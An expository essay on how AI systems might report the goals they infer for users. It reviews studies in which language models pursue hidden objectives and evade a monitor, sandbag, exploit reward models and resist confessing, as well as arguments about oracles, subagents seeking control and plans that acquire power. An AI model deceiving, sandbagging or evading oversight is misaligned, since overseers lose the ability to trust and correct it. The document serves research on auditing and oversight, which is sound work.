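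The simulator gives no warning about an arm that follows a different goal, though it may describe its users very well. It could be the better tool if engineers want a description of what people believe about themselves.

To train or test a translator, engineers need cases where they know what the system has inferred without relying on the user's opinion of the report. Researchers have so far created few such cases for goals that a system infers about a person. They have created them for goals and habits that they gave to language models through written instructions or training.

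### Confessing to a goal in the prompt

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to admit mistakes. They wrote 385 school-level factual questions and made two short exchanges from each. In one, the model answers correctly and then confirms the answer when asked whether it was true. In the other, it answers wrongly and then admits it. These 770 exchanges contain nothing about goals or secrets.

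The researchers then gave the model long tasks in which it helped a user with an everyday job, such as planning travel or learning about a topic. In half of the runs, its instructions also contained a hidden objective that the user would not have wanted, and told the model to keep it confidential. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model whether it had a hidden objective and what it was. They scored its admissions with the F1 score:

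F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's reports of a hidden objective that are true, and recall is the share of hidden objectives that it reports. Ordinary GPT-4.1 never reported one, so it scored 0. After training, the average score across the four tasks was 0.98, and the model reported a hidden objective in at most 1% of cases where it had none.

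Describing the objective was harder for the trained model than admitting to having one. Li and colleagues split each objective into three details and counted a detail as revealed if it came up in at least five of ten repeated interrogations. The trained model revealed 28–100% of the details, depending on the task, and the ordinary model revealed none. Also giving the model an innocent objective to use as a cover story didn't change the results in three of the four tasks.

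The training changed what the model reported, but the model still completed its hidden objectives and evaded a monitoring program about as often as before. A confession therefore protects the user only if someone asks for it in time and acts on the answer.

Further experiments help explain why the training worked. When the researchers trained the model only to admit wrong answers that they had written for it, and not to produce those answers itself, it no longer revealed any details. They also used very difficult questions that the model consistently got wrong. Teaching it to answer in line with the facts, against its belief, removed most of the benefit, while teaching it to answer in line with its mistaken belief restored much of it. This suggests that engineers who want faithful reports should train on what the system believes, even where it is wrong. The researchers could find out what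 GPT-4.1 believed about a factual question by asking it the question ten times, but there is no similarly simple way to find out what goal a system has inferred.

The model may also have become more open partly because it became less obedient. Its system instructions told it to keep the secret, and after training it followed system instructions less often when they conflicted with a user's request, in 61% of cases instead of 72%. Li and colleagues think this contributed to the improvement but was probably not the main cause.

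The most important limit for goal reports is that the hidden objectives were in the prompt, so the model did not have to learn them from examples or infer them from anyone's behaviour. This is similar to handing the coffee robot a note that reads "ignore the laptop" and later asking what the note said. Li and colleagues also asked their trained model about work that the ordinary GPT-4.1 had done. The trained model did worse than when it reported on its own work, but still far better than the ordinary model, even though it had never pursued the objective. They warn that a model might learn to pursue an objective from examples without being able to put it into words.

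### Goals and habits planted by training

Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit flaws in a reward model and to conceal this. Four teams of researchers who did not know the objective then tried to discover it, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The result is encouraging because the objective came from training, but it covers only one model, and a team can't repeat the exercise once it knows the objective.

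Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator that can repeat the exercise as often as needed. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattering users, inventing citations and favouring one country's interests, in copies of a language model. They did this in two ways, by training the model on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour or on documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways. This made 56 models, and they checked that each one still showed its behaviour. The investigator questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end. An audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

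| What the investigator could use | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a tool that has the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus a tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The honesty tool probably did harm because it often made models report faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads. A goal report could be wrong in the same way. If engineers train a robot to sound candid, it may report that it ignored the laptop when it didn't.

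The way the researchers planted a behaviour also mattered. Across all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of audits on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. It succeeded in 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training. The coffee robot also learns from demonstrations, so the lower figure may be the better guide to how often an audit of it would succeed, although nobody has trained the robot to hide anything.

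These success rates are generous, because an audit counts as a success even if nine of its ten guesses are wrong. The audits also can't show how often the investigator would report a planted behaviour in a model that has none, because every model in the collection has one.

### Training models to describe their own training

A model can sometimes describe habits it picked up in training, but not reliably. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to make these descriptions more reliable with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that engineers can attach to a model. They made several hundred copies of a language model and trained each to have a known behaviour, such as always choosing the cheapest home. They then trained a single adapter that makes any of these copies describe its behaviour when asked. A final round of training taught the adapter to prefer accurate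 descriptions to invented ones. Engineers can then attach the adapter to a new copy whose behaviour they don't know.

The investigator from AuditBench succeeded in 59% of audits with this tool. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next best tool, but AuditBench reports 58.0% for its best tool, so the lead may be very small. The adapter produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

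The most important result for goal reports comes from a copy of the model in Marks and colleagues' study. That model has 52 habits, such as exploiting particular flaws in how a reward model scores answers, and all of them serve the goal of getting high scores. Over 100 questions, the model reported 16 of the habits with the adapter and 2 without it, but it never reported the goal. A coffee robot's report with the same gap might list "keeps the cup level" and "takes the short route" but not mention what those habits were for.

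False alarms are a serious problem too. Shenoy and colleagues tested the adapter on two models that other researchers had trained to *sandbag*, or deliberately perform badly on tests. Ten earlier detection methods had failed to identify them reliably. The adapter claimed some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of its answers about these two models, but also in 15.8% of its answers about models with other faults. Suppose that one model in ten sandbags, and the adapter claims that a particular model does. The probability that the claim is true is

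0.10 × 0.330 / (0.10 × 0.330 + 0.90 × 0.158) ≈ 0.19

so about four out of five such claims would be false. Repeated questions would help only if the wrong answers varied from one question to the next.

Many of the false reports describe behaviours from the adapter's own training examples, especially when Shenoy and colleagues attached it to the original model, which had none of the planted behaviours. When they added harmless examples to an adapter's training, it became less likely to report harmful behaviour, and correct descriptions of one group of models fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. The reports therefore depend on the adapter's training as well as on the model it describes.

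Planted behaviours are also unusually clear-cut. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, looked at unplanned side effects. They downloaded 213 adapted models that other people had published for various purposes. They gave each one 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories and compared its answers with those of the original model. They then trained adapters to report whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category.

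The table gives the results for models based on Qwen3-14B. The middle column is for a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, and the last is for the researchers' own adapter:

| Test | Always giving the commonest answer | Classifier | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| New models, familiar categories | 64.6% | 66.4% | 72.6% |
| Familiar models, new categories | 43.7% | 64.8% | 66.9% |
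| New models, new categories | 48.4% | 45.0% | 56.3% |

When both the model and the category were new, the adapter was only eight points better than always giving the same answer. For models based on Gemma 3, it scored 51.9%, against 51.0% for that baseline. Yoshida and colleagues accept that these scores show no clear practical advantage over the classifier, but point out that an adapter can also describe in words what has changed. Without an adapter, the Qwen models scored 12.9% on the familiar categories, far worse than random guessing.

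Yoshida and colleagues also tested more directly whether the reports depend on what the models had learned. They took pairs of models in which one had become safer and the other riskier, and copied parts of one model's internal activity into the other while it wrote its report. With their adapter, copying the activity that came from the extra training moved the report towards the other model's answer. With an ordinary adapter, the effect was weaker and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Engineers could similarly change the part of the coffee robot's network that seems to represent the laptop and check whether the report changes to match. The test used only pairs of models that had already reported correctly, so it helps explain only the successful reports.

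### Reading the internals with a second model

Engineers can train a second model to read the first model's *activations* (the numbers that pass between its layers as it works) instead of asking the first model to describe itself. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) insert activations from one language model into another and train the second to answer questions about them in ordinary language. They train it on about a million examples of tasks such as working out the first model's instructions or predicting nearby words in a text.

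In one test, twenty models had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading internals. In another test, the models followed an instruction they received in code and never mentioned. The oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the earlier method.

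The test closest to a goal report used models that had each learned to answer as if the user were a man or a woman, and to deny knowing the user's gender. An oracle with a smaller set of training examples identified the gender 91% of the time. With the next best learning rate, its accuracy fell to 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. A person's goal would be harder to identify because it has many more than two possible values.

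Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracle often guesses wrongly and answers even when its confidence is low. Asking it to state its confidence might not help. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites research in which language models' stated confidence barely predicted whether they were right, although a simple program could predict this from their internals.

An oracle can also give a correct answer for the wrong reason. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that it might reconstruct the text the first model was reading and answer from that alone. An oracle attached to the coffee robot could likewise reconstruct the demonstrations and infer the user's goal from them. Its report would then describe its own inference, which may differ from the robot's. Like the human simulator, the oracle would seem accurate as long as the two inferences agreed.

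*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies oracles trained on activations from a model with a secret word. These oracles can develop blind spots for particular concepts instead of getting better at reading that model. If engineers trained an oracle only on activations from the coffee robot, they would need to check that it could still detect a concern about the laptop.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train a language model to describe activations in words without labelled answers. A second language model tries to rebuild each activation from the description alone. The researchers train both models together and score them on how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original. No reviewer takes part, so the training doesn't reward descriptions for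 pleasing one. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that the descriptions became more informative as the reconstructions improved.

A good reconstruction shows that the description carries information, but not that its ordinary meaning is true. The two models could in principle come to use some phrases as a private code. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* considers a description that mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe. The paper calls such a description unlikely to be true of the underlying computation, but doesn't call it false, because its truth can't be ruled out. Engineers checking a description of an inferred goal would have even less to compare it with.

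### Three checks and their limits

Engineers can check a goal report by using it to predict the system's behaviour, by comparing it with other readouts of the system, or by testing the reporting method on goals they planted.

| Check | What a good result shows | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting behaviour | The report fits the system's choices in the cases tested | Which of several goals with the same choices the system holds |
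| Agreement between readouts | The report doesn't depend on one method's peculiarities | That the methods don't share a mistake |
| Planted goals | How often the method is right and how often it raises false alarms | That it works for goals nobody planted |

#### Predicting behaviour

For the first check, engineers show the report to someone who hasn't seen the system and ask them to predict its choices in new situations. They also need predictions from someone who hasn't read the report, because people can predict many of the choices by common sense alone. Researchers have tested written principles extracted from people's ratings in much the same way.

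Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering*, predict language models' choices from numbers instead of sentences. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a mug or receiving $5,000, and repeated each question in both orders. They then gave each outcome x an average value μ(x) and a spread σ(x), so that

P(model prefers x to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

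where Φ converts the gap between the two values into a probability. If the values differ by 1 and the square root is also 1, the model should prefer x about 84% of the time. For GPT-4o, the fitted values predicted 92.0% of choices that the researchers had held back. For a program that chose at random, the figure was 50.3%.

This is good evidence that a compact list of values can describe how a model answers such questions. But the model made these choices only in written answers, and it might act differently during a task. A report can also predict most choices correctly and still be wrong about the ones that matter. If the coffee robot's route goes near the laptop on one trip in twenty, a report that is wrong about the laptop can still predict 95% of trips. Engineers should therefore pick cases where the reported goal and the alternatives lead to different choices, as in the user's review.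 This isn't always possible, because some goals, like the two rewards for walking down the corridor, lead to the same choice in every case.

The check also needs care with a robot that only reports, because a system's behaviour reflects the goal it pursues, which may not be the goal it has inferred for the user. Such a robot makes no trips of its own, so engineers could ask it to predict which route the user would choose, or feed its inference to a route planner in simulation, and compare the result with the report.

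#### Agreement between readouts

If several methods read the same goal from a system, their agreement can be strong evidence. Suppose there are ten possible goals and two methods each find the right one 60% of the time. If their mistakes are independent and fall evenly on the nine wrong goals, they agree on the right goal in 36% of cases and on a wrong one in about 1.8%:

P(right | both agree) = 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.4 × 0.4 / 9) ≈ 0.95

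If the two methods always make the same mistakes, their agreement adds nothing and the probability stays at 60%.

The methods are seldom independent. Mazeika and colleagues found that a simple program could read a model's values from its activations, and that in larger models it predicted choices almost as well as values fitted directly to those choices. But they trained the program on the same choices, so its success shows that the activations contain the information but doesn't provide a separate check on what the model values. Two introspection adapters trained on the same planted behaviours might produce the same false reports. Two reporters trained on users' approval could agree because both predict what the user wants to hear.

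Agreement between methods is more informative when the methods are likely to fail in different ways. For the coffee robot, engineers could compare its own sentence with an oracle's reading of its activations and with the routes its planner chooses. If the sentence mentions the laptop but the reading and the routes show no sign of it, the sentence probably pleases people without matching what the robot has learned. However, the disagreement doesn't establish which method is wrong, since the oracle may have missed something the robot did learn.

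#### Planted goals

Engineers know the correct answer only for planted goals, so planted goals are the best way to measure how often a reporting method succeeds. They are useful for goal reports only if engineers also test the method on systems with no planted goal, as Li and colleagues did, and count the false alarms.

The most revealing test for the coffee robot would deliberately lead it to wrong inferences. Engineers could simulate a user who cares about the laptop but is careless near it during the demonstrations, let the robot learn from those demonstrations, and confirm from its planned routes that it had concluded the laptop doesn't matter. A faithful reporter should then report that wrong conclusion. A reporter that instead describes a concern for the laptop is reporting what the simulated user wants, not what the robot has learned. Both reporters would pass if engineers tested only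 users whose goals the robot inferred correctly.

Results from planted goals may not carry over to goals that arise in other ways. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model, so a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that emerges gradually. In a related result, Shenoy and colleagues found that the adapter described a behaviour in 8–10% of answers when the model had the behaviour before they trained the adapter, compared with 22–26% when they added the behaviour afterwards. A robot that has been learning about its user for a year is probably more like the harder case.

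A system might also report faithfully only when engineers are testing it. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) raises the possibility that models that understand themselves better could behave differently during evaluation than in use. It recommends that, where the stakes are high, engineers always check a model's descriptions of itself against more rigorous methods, such as examining its internals or running experiments that change its inputs. The coffee robot's engineers could do this during ordinary deliveries by occasionally moving the laptop and comparing the robot's planned routes with those its report would predict.

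## Whether finding goals can be separated from acting on goals

A coffee robot that shows its user a goal report and keeps its arm still until they answer has separated finding the goal from acting on it, but only in one sense. The robot may have worded the report to win a quick approval. Its goal may exist only as part of the program that moves the arm, so that nobody can hand it to another machine. Or the report itself may have made the user start worrying about the laptop. People who disagree about whether the separation is possible often have different kinds of separation in mind, and four of them matter for goal reports:

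| Separation in | What it requires of the coffee robot |
|---|---|
| Time | Nothing acts on the inferred goal until the user has replied |
| Incentives | The robot gains nothing from what the user does with the report |
| Representation | Engineers can take the goal out of the robot, read it and give it to another machine |
| Effects | Working out the goal leaves the table and the user as they were |

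Separation in time is the easiest kind to achieve, because engineers can lock the arm until the user replies, but it doesn't guarantee any of the other kinds.

### A system with nothing to gain

Some researchers doubt that a very capable system could lack goals of its own. They rely on *coherence arguments*, which show that others can take advantage of anyone who has preferences but does not follow probability theory and expected utility theory. Rohin Shah replies in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* that these arguments apply only to a system that already has preferences, and don't show that an intelligent system must have any. A program can select actions without searching through them and rating their consequences, and Shah sees no reason why such a program could not be intelligent.

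The discussion of Shah's essay gives the example of a program that proves or disproves statements from a database of facts. The program could be described as maximising a utility function that equals 1 once it has settled the statement, but a rock could likewise be described as maximising how well its molecules hold together. Shah warns that if people ask the program which action would lead to the highest value of some function, and then carry out the answer, the resulting behaviour is goal-directed. It is therefore safer to ask a goal reporter what the user wants than to ask it how to get the user what they want.

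Shah claims only that such systems are possible, not that he knows how to build them. He expects advanced AI to be goal-directed by default because goal-directed systems are economically efficient. One critic argues that competition may push the alternatives towards goal-directed behaviour. Shah answers that a system with some chance of causing a catastrophe is less efficient than it looks, though developers may underestimate that chance. A goal reporter probably faces less competitive pressure than whatever acts on its reports, because it only has to describe what someone wants.

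It is also hard to check whether a finished system has goals. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure this objectively. One existing measure counts a system as goal-directed if we can predict its behaviour well by assuming it is pursuing a certain goal. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse in a maze that contains no cheese. Every path is equally good for getting cheese, so we can't tell a mouse that wants cheese from one that wanders at random. Even when a mouse runs to a piece of cheese, it might want that particular piece, any piece, or just to stop being hungry.

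Any test for whether a reporter has goals would depend on similar judgements. Engineers can more easily check the narrower question of whether anything in training rewards the reporter for what happens after it reports.

### An oracle that doesn't know it exists

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposes building a system without the self-knowledge it would need to influence anyone. In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, he describes a system that builds a model of the world by learning to fill in missing pieces of a large body of data, such as everything on the internet. The model doesn't mark anything as "me". The system might learn from the news that a supercomputer in Mexico is running an AI project, but not connect that project to itself.

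People would ask this system for predictions. To look for a cancer cure, they would ask for the least improbable scenario in which someone discovers one in the next ten years. To find out about the coffee robot's user, they could ask what the user would tell a friend about cups and laptops. To manipulate people, a system has to predict the effects of its own answers, and this one doesn't represent itself as giving answers. Byrnes also suggests asking about scenarios in which nobody has access to an AI oracle, so that the system doesn't have to predict what something like itself would say.

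Byrnes presents the idea as brainstorming, and he corrected two of his examples after publication. The main objection in the discussion is that a system often predicts the world better if it knows that it affects the world. Nobody knows how to keep it from learning this, or how to tell in advance whether it will. Byrnes replies that manipulation requires a system to know both what it is doing and what that causes in the world. Engineers would struggle to remove every trace of the system's influence from its data, but he thinks they have a better chance of keeping records of its internal workings out of its world model, which is a software design problem. His critic accepts that such a system would probably be safe if anyone could build it.

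In the discussion of Shah's essay, Byrnes proposes a system that doesn't answer questions either. Engineers would take the world model out of a capable AI and let people browse it like an encyclopaedia. They could look up Alzheimer's disease and find it explained through related concepts, or test how the modelled journalists and politicians would respond to a political movement against squirrels. The coffee robot's engineers could look up "laptop" in its model of the user.

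Browsing removes one source of error, because the system writes no report that it could slant. But it requires a world model that anyone can read easily, and current methods for reading a language model's activations are far from making that possible.

### Scientist AI

A larger project aims to build a predictor whose answers don't serve any goals of its own. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. LawZero's system, Scientist AI, has a Predictor that answers questions and a separate Scaffold that decides what to release or do.

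*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by a team under Bengio, describes the Predictor. It receives a question about y in a context x and estimates

P₀(y | x, data)

where P₀ stands for the assumptions it starts with. The formula gives the probability that someone with those assumptions should assign to y after seeing the data. The paper calls the Predictor honest if its starting assumptions, its data and the kind of model it uses fix its answers, and the effects of those answers play no part.

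It would be especially useful for goal reports that the training data record statements as things people said, without assuming they are true. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company stating that its product is safe, where the Predictor treats the product's actual safety as a separate question. In the same way, the coffee robot's data would record "I don't mind about the laptop" as something its user said on a certain day. The remark would count as evidence about what the user wants, but the user's routes and later choices could outweigh it, which matters because people sometimes defend choices they never made.

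The central safety feature is *consequence invariance*, which means that training never rewards the Predictor for what its answers cause. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that, under certain conditions, the chance of training a dangerous Predictor is extremely small. To cause serious harm, the Predictor would have to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many answers, and nothing in the training encourages that. Separate code handles any searching or tool use the wider system needs, and a guardrail withholds any answer it rates as too risky.

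This is a strong case for separation in incentives, but the arguments in the 2026 paper are semi-formal by its own description. They also depend on the Predictor coming close to the ideal probabilities, and whether engineers can train a large network to do that is an empirical question. Funding to answer it is now available, with C$150 million committed by Canada and €100 million by Germany, according to a Polish news report, TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. Be Giant describes the system as still under construction in late 2026, so the case for Scientist AI rests mostly on argument so far.

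### Deciding what to think about

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) that even a system that only answers questions has goals, because it has to decide how to look for the answers. It has to plan what to learn, extract what matters from its data and pick one reply from a vast number of possibilities. When you tell someone that it's 7:30, your answer depends on a watch you bought and skills you learned as a child, even if you don't feel that you are pursuing a goal. Yudkowsky fears that a powerful search for answers will have side effects that nobody intended. In his most extreme example, the AI fills the universe with tiny users who ask questions that are easy to answer.

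In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) answer a version of this argument about systems that learn to imitate people. In that version, predicting well requires a part of the system, the *subagent*, to direct attention towards whatever will make the prediction accurate. The subagent will then supposedly try to gain complete control over humanity, because most goals are easier to achieve with it.

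The reply depends on how the subagent would model its own choices. Cohen and Hutter compare two models:

- *Model N*: a choice about what to think about affects only the rest of the calculation, and therefore the accuracy of the prediction.
- *Model M*: the same choice also changes the state of a computer on Earth, and through it the rest of the world.

A computer that works properly has no visible effect on its surroundings until the calculation is finished, so both models fit everything the subagent has observed. Model N is much simpler, so a subagent that favours simple explanations will use it. It will then see no way to take over anything, because in Model N its choices have no effect beyond the calculation.

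One objection is that the subagent needs to know a lot about Earth to predict people, and Earth includes the computer. Cohen and Hutter accept this, but point out that choosing between actions requires knowing what would follow from actions the subagent doesn't take. Facts about Earth cover only what does happen. Model M therefore needs an extra rule connecting every possible choice to the computer's memory, which makes the model more complex.

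This reply works well for a goal reporter that learns from a fixed record of demonstrations. It works less well for one whose score depends on what the user says after reading the report, because events after the calculation then affect the score, and Model N leaves them out. Such a reporter would predict its scores better with something closer to Model M, which is another reason to avoid riggable learning.

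The reply doesn't cover today's chatbots either. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) points out that the leading language models are reinforcement learning agents that their developers hold close to a predictive model, rather than pure predictors. The paper shows that this restraint can fail, so a company that asked its chatbot to report users' goals could not assume that it was as safe as a pure imitator.

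### Planning what to remember

Christiano describes another way for a system to start planning, even if its designers want it to ignore the future. The system in *Optimization and goals* has two parts. A chooses the action that people would approve of most at that moment, using only what is in memory. S updates the memory after each observation:

action = A(memory)

new memory = S(memory, observation)

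The trainers adjust both parts to maximise total approval over time. A can't plan, because it only matches the current memory to an action. S can't store everything, and if it kept only what was useful for the next step, it would lose the rest. Training therefore favours an S that predicts what will be useful later and stores that.

During training, what the system stores can't change what happens next, because the examples come from actions that earlier versions of it took. Once people start using the system, what it stores can affect what happens next. Christiano imagines a system that falsely "remembers" a request to write down some fact. Writing it down loses a little approval now, since nobody asked for it, but the system can read the note later and get more approval. A reporter with a small memory might likewise record that the coffee robot's user asked for a daily warning about the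 laptop, because a user who hears the warning every day gives more predictable answers.

Christiano considers four responses and finds none satisfactory. Designers could assume that every capable system has goals, which he thinks is probably premature. They could train the memory to be useful only for the next step and hope it also works over longer periods. They could let people approve each change to the memory, but engineers would then have to work out how the system should store its knowledge. Or they could wait until the problem appears. He doesn't know whether goal-directed behaviour would emerge before or after human-level ability, and he distrusts designs that are safe only within a narrow range of ability.

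A reporter for narrow tasks can avoid much of this problem. It can reread the whole record of demonstrations and answers for each report and then erase its working memory, so nothing it stores can help with a later report. This makes it *myopic* as *Underspecification of Oracle AI* uses the term: a myopic oracle chooses each prediction only by how that prediction turns out. The method works when the record is a few dozen trips with a coffee cup. A system that had to report what someone values after watching them for thirty years would have too much to reread and would need to decide what to keep.

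### Taking the goal out of the system

Charlie Steiner used to hope that value learning would produce something like a utility function, which engineers could pass to a separate planner. In *The AI is the model*, he explains why he gave up on this. A person's wish to go to the gym only makes sense within a simplified model of the world that contains the person, the gym and the idea of going there. It isn't a wish for an exact arrangement of atoms. A utility function that worked without the simplified model would have to assign a number to every possible history of the world, since people care about how long things last and how they change.

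Even a toy world has too many histories to list in a table. With 20 yes-or-no facts at each of 50 moments, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. The planner therefore has to keep using the simplified model. If engineers also train the two together, each adapts to the other. Steiner compares the result to two trees that have grown into each other. People may also have preferences about how an AI should reason, and learning these could change the planner itself.

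The coffee robot's reward function avoids the problem because someone chose three features and assumed that the reward for a trip is the sum of the rewards at each moment. Steiner allows for special cases like this but warns against counting on them. For broader goals, the best reply is that a planner can consult a value model without merging with it. Engineers can train the value model first, freeze it and log every query the planner sends it. The log would also serve as a partial goal report, because it would show how the value model rates the situations that affect the planner's decisions.

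But the planner would exploit the mistakes of a frozen model, as the Pong agent did, so people would have to keep checking the log and correcting the model. Steiner's argument therefore rules out a complete statement of human values that a planner could use on its own, but not reports that cover the decision at hand.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a common way to train language models on people's ratings, raises a more practical difficulty. DPO directly adjusts the language model to favour the answers people preferred, while keeping it close to its original behaviour, and doesn't train a reward model first. No separate part of the system holds the inferred goal, and the model has already learned to act on that goal before anyone can read a report of it.

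Engineers can still calculate a reward function from the result. If a language model strikes the best possible balance between earning reward and staying close to its original behaviour, then

reward of an answer = τ × log(probability after training / probability before) + constant

Here τ measures how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour, and the constant is the same for all answers to one prompt. DPO uses this formula to turn probabilities into rewards, puts those rewards into the noisy-choice model, and adjusts the probabilities until that model predicts people's ratings.

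Suppose training raises the probability of a polite answer from 20% to 40% and lowers that of a blunt one from 40% to 20%. With τ = 0.5, the difference in reward is

0.5 × log(0.4 / 0.2) − 0.5 × log(0.2 / 0.4) ≈ 0.69

Under the noisy-choice model with β = 1, people would then prefer the polite answer about two-thirds of the time.

The constant cancels only when both answers respond to the same prompt. Engineers can therefore recover how much people prefer politeness in one reply, but not whether they care more about that reply or a reply to someone else. They also need the original model to tell whether an answer is probable because people liked it or because similar answers were common in the text the model first learned from.

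The formula also gives a reward function for almost any policy, however it was trained, much as some reward function fits any human behaviour. Engineers should therefore check that the recovered rewards predict ratings not used in training. Even then, they have a score for each answer, not a readable report. They could show people the highest-scoring answers, or extract written principles from the scores, as researchers have done with human ratings. If they do this before release, people still see the goal before anyone outside the laboratory sees the behaviour.

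### Experiments

Some goals don't show until circumstances change. A lid on the cup, for example, would help the robot tell the user who dislikes spills from the one who dislikes having the cup near the laptop at all.

Suppose the detour is worth −0.5 points to either user because it takes longer. Once the cup has a lid, the short route is worth 0 to the user who dislikes spills and −1 to the other. The first user now prefers the short route by 0.5 points, and the second still prefers the detour by 0.5. With β = 2, each makes their preferred choice about 73% of the time. If the robot considers both kinds of user equally likely and then sees its user take the short route, the probability that the user only dislikes spills rises to 73%. A second short trip raises it to 88%.

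This way of finding the goal requires someone to put the lid on, so it does not achieve separation in effects. Asking the user to imagine a lid takes less effort and is often good enough. But people can be wrong about how they would react, and some learn what they like only by trying it. Even ReQueST, which asks only about imagined behaviour, learned its driving simulator from random actions.

Experiments do not have to pursue the inferred goal, however. Fitting a lid is equally useful whichever of the two goals is right, and the robot can still report the goal it infers before it delivers any coffee on its own. The greater risk is that the incentive to learn goals also gives the robot an incentive to act. If a robot chooses its own experiments to learn as much as possible, the most informative one may be to pour coffee on the laptop and see what the user does. The robot could instead propose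 experiments, explain its reasons, and let people choose and carry them out.

### Reports that come true, and plans that do harm

Reports also affect people, and engineers can't prevent this entirely, because a report that changed nothing in its reader's mind would be pointless. Some reports become true because someone reads them. Suppose the household robot's owner has no preference about the evening and goes along with whatever the robot tells them. Either "you want to cook" or "you want to wash clothes" would be accurate once the owner read it, so the robot can't use accuracy to choose between them.

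Scientist AI deals with this by dividing the work between a Predictor and a Scaffold. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) explains that the Predictor treats each possible report as set from outside, not as evidence about the owner. It can then estimate what would follow from each report without having to find one that comes true. The Scaffold chooses between the reports, and Bengio and colleagues ask that it follow criteria that people have written in advance and can audit. For the household robot, one criterion could be to offer both options whenever the owner seems undecided. The report would still affect the owner, but people could find out why the robot worded it as it did.

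The system's answers can also be dangerous. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* recounts a conversation in which John Wentworth imagines a list of every plan that could cure cancer. He argues that most plans that would work involve acquiring power and resources, and that most ways of doing this are bad for people, because few plans respect everything people value. An honest system that only printed plans would therefore still print dangerous ones, and the people reading them might not recognise the danger.

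A critic in the discussion of this dialogue replaces curing cancer with other tasks, from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same form in each case but fails for chess, so Wentworth's side has to explain how difficult a task must be before it becomes dangerous. Nobody can say exactly, but one participant suggests that the danger depends on how hard the task is and how closely it involves the outside world. By that standard, proving a mathematical conjecture would be safer than planning a billion-dollar company.

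Most goal reports contain no plan. "You want coffee soon and without spills" doesn't specify how to bring it, so the danger arises later, when something searches for a plan. Reports that show sample behaviour are an exception, because producing a clip of the best possible trip requires such a search. The search is harmless when the goal is to put a cup on a table. For a goal such as running a city well, a report in this form would already be a plan, and its readers would have to judge it as one.

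### After the user approves

Language models may already be able to write good goal reports. In *evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argues that GPT-4 gave sensible answers to ethical questions and usually followed the intention behind an instruction. He distinguishes understanding human values from *value identification*, having a function that people can consult about how good any outcome is. A system that only understands values might lie about them or stay silent. He thought GPT-4 could tell people which outcomes were good nearly as well as an average person, and he expected its successors to be adequate for this purpose.

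Barnett doesn't claim that GPT-4 cared about those values. As he summarises it, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reply that stating values was never the hard part. Soares recalls earlier researchers arguing that an AI could of course read Wikipedia and observe some people, "but the hard bit is in making it care". Barnett answers that the institute once presented both stating values and making an AI care about them as hard. He cites a talk in which Soares used the story of Mickey Mouse and the enchanted broom as a realistic picture of AI. The broom floods the room because Mickey told it to fill a cauldron without stating everything else he wanted.

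Barnett makes a good case that stating values has turned out easier than some researchers expected. But he and his critics agree that an accurate statement of what people want doesn't make a machine pursue it.

Barnett's evidence also concerns ordinary questions about people in general. A language model may know that people dislike coffee spilled on their laptops without knowing that a particular laptop is broken and about to be thrown away. Barnett also imagines in passing that engineers could connect the model's judgements to a powerful optimiser. The model's ability to answer everyday questions as well as an average person doesn't show how it would rate the outcomes the optimiser would find.

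The least risky choice is to let the user act on the report. This works when the report helps someone decide which job to apply for, but it defeats the purpose of a coffee robot. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay adds that a system that only gives advice is slow, because people have to carry out its suggestions, and that competitors might build machines that act on their own.

If a machine acts instead, engineers have to make it pursue the approved goal, which Soares and his colleagues consider the hardest part. The report can't make the machine do this, but it gives engineers a standard to test the machine against.

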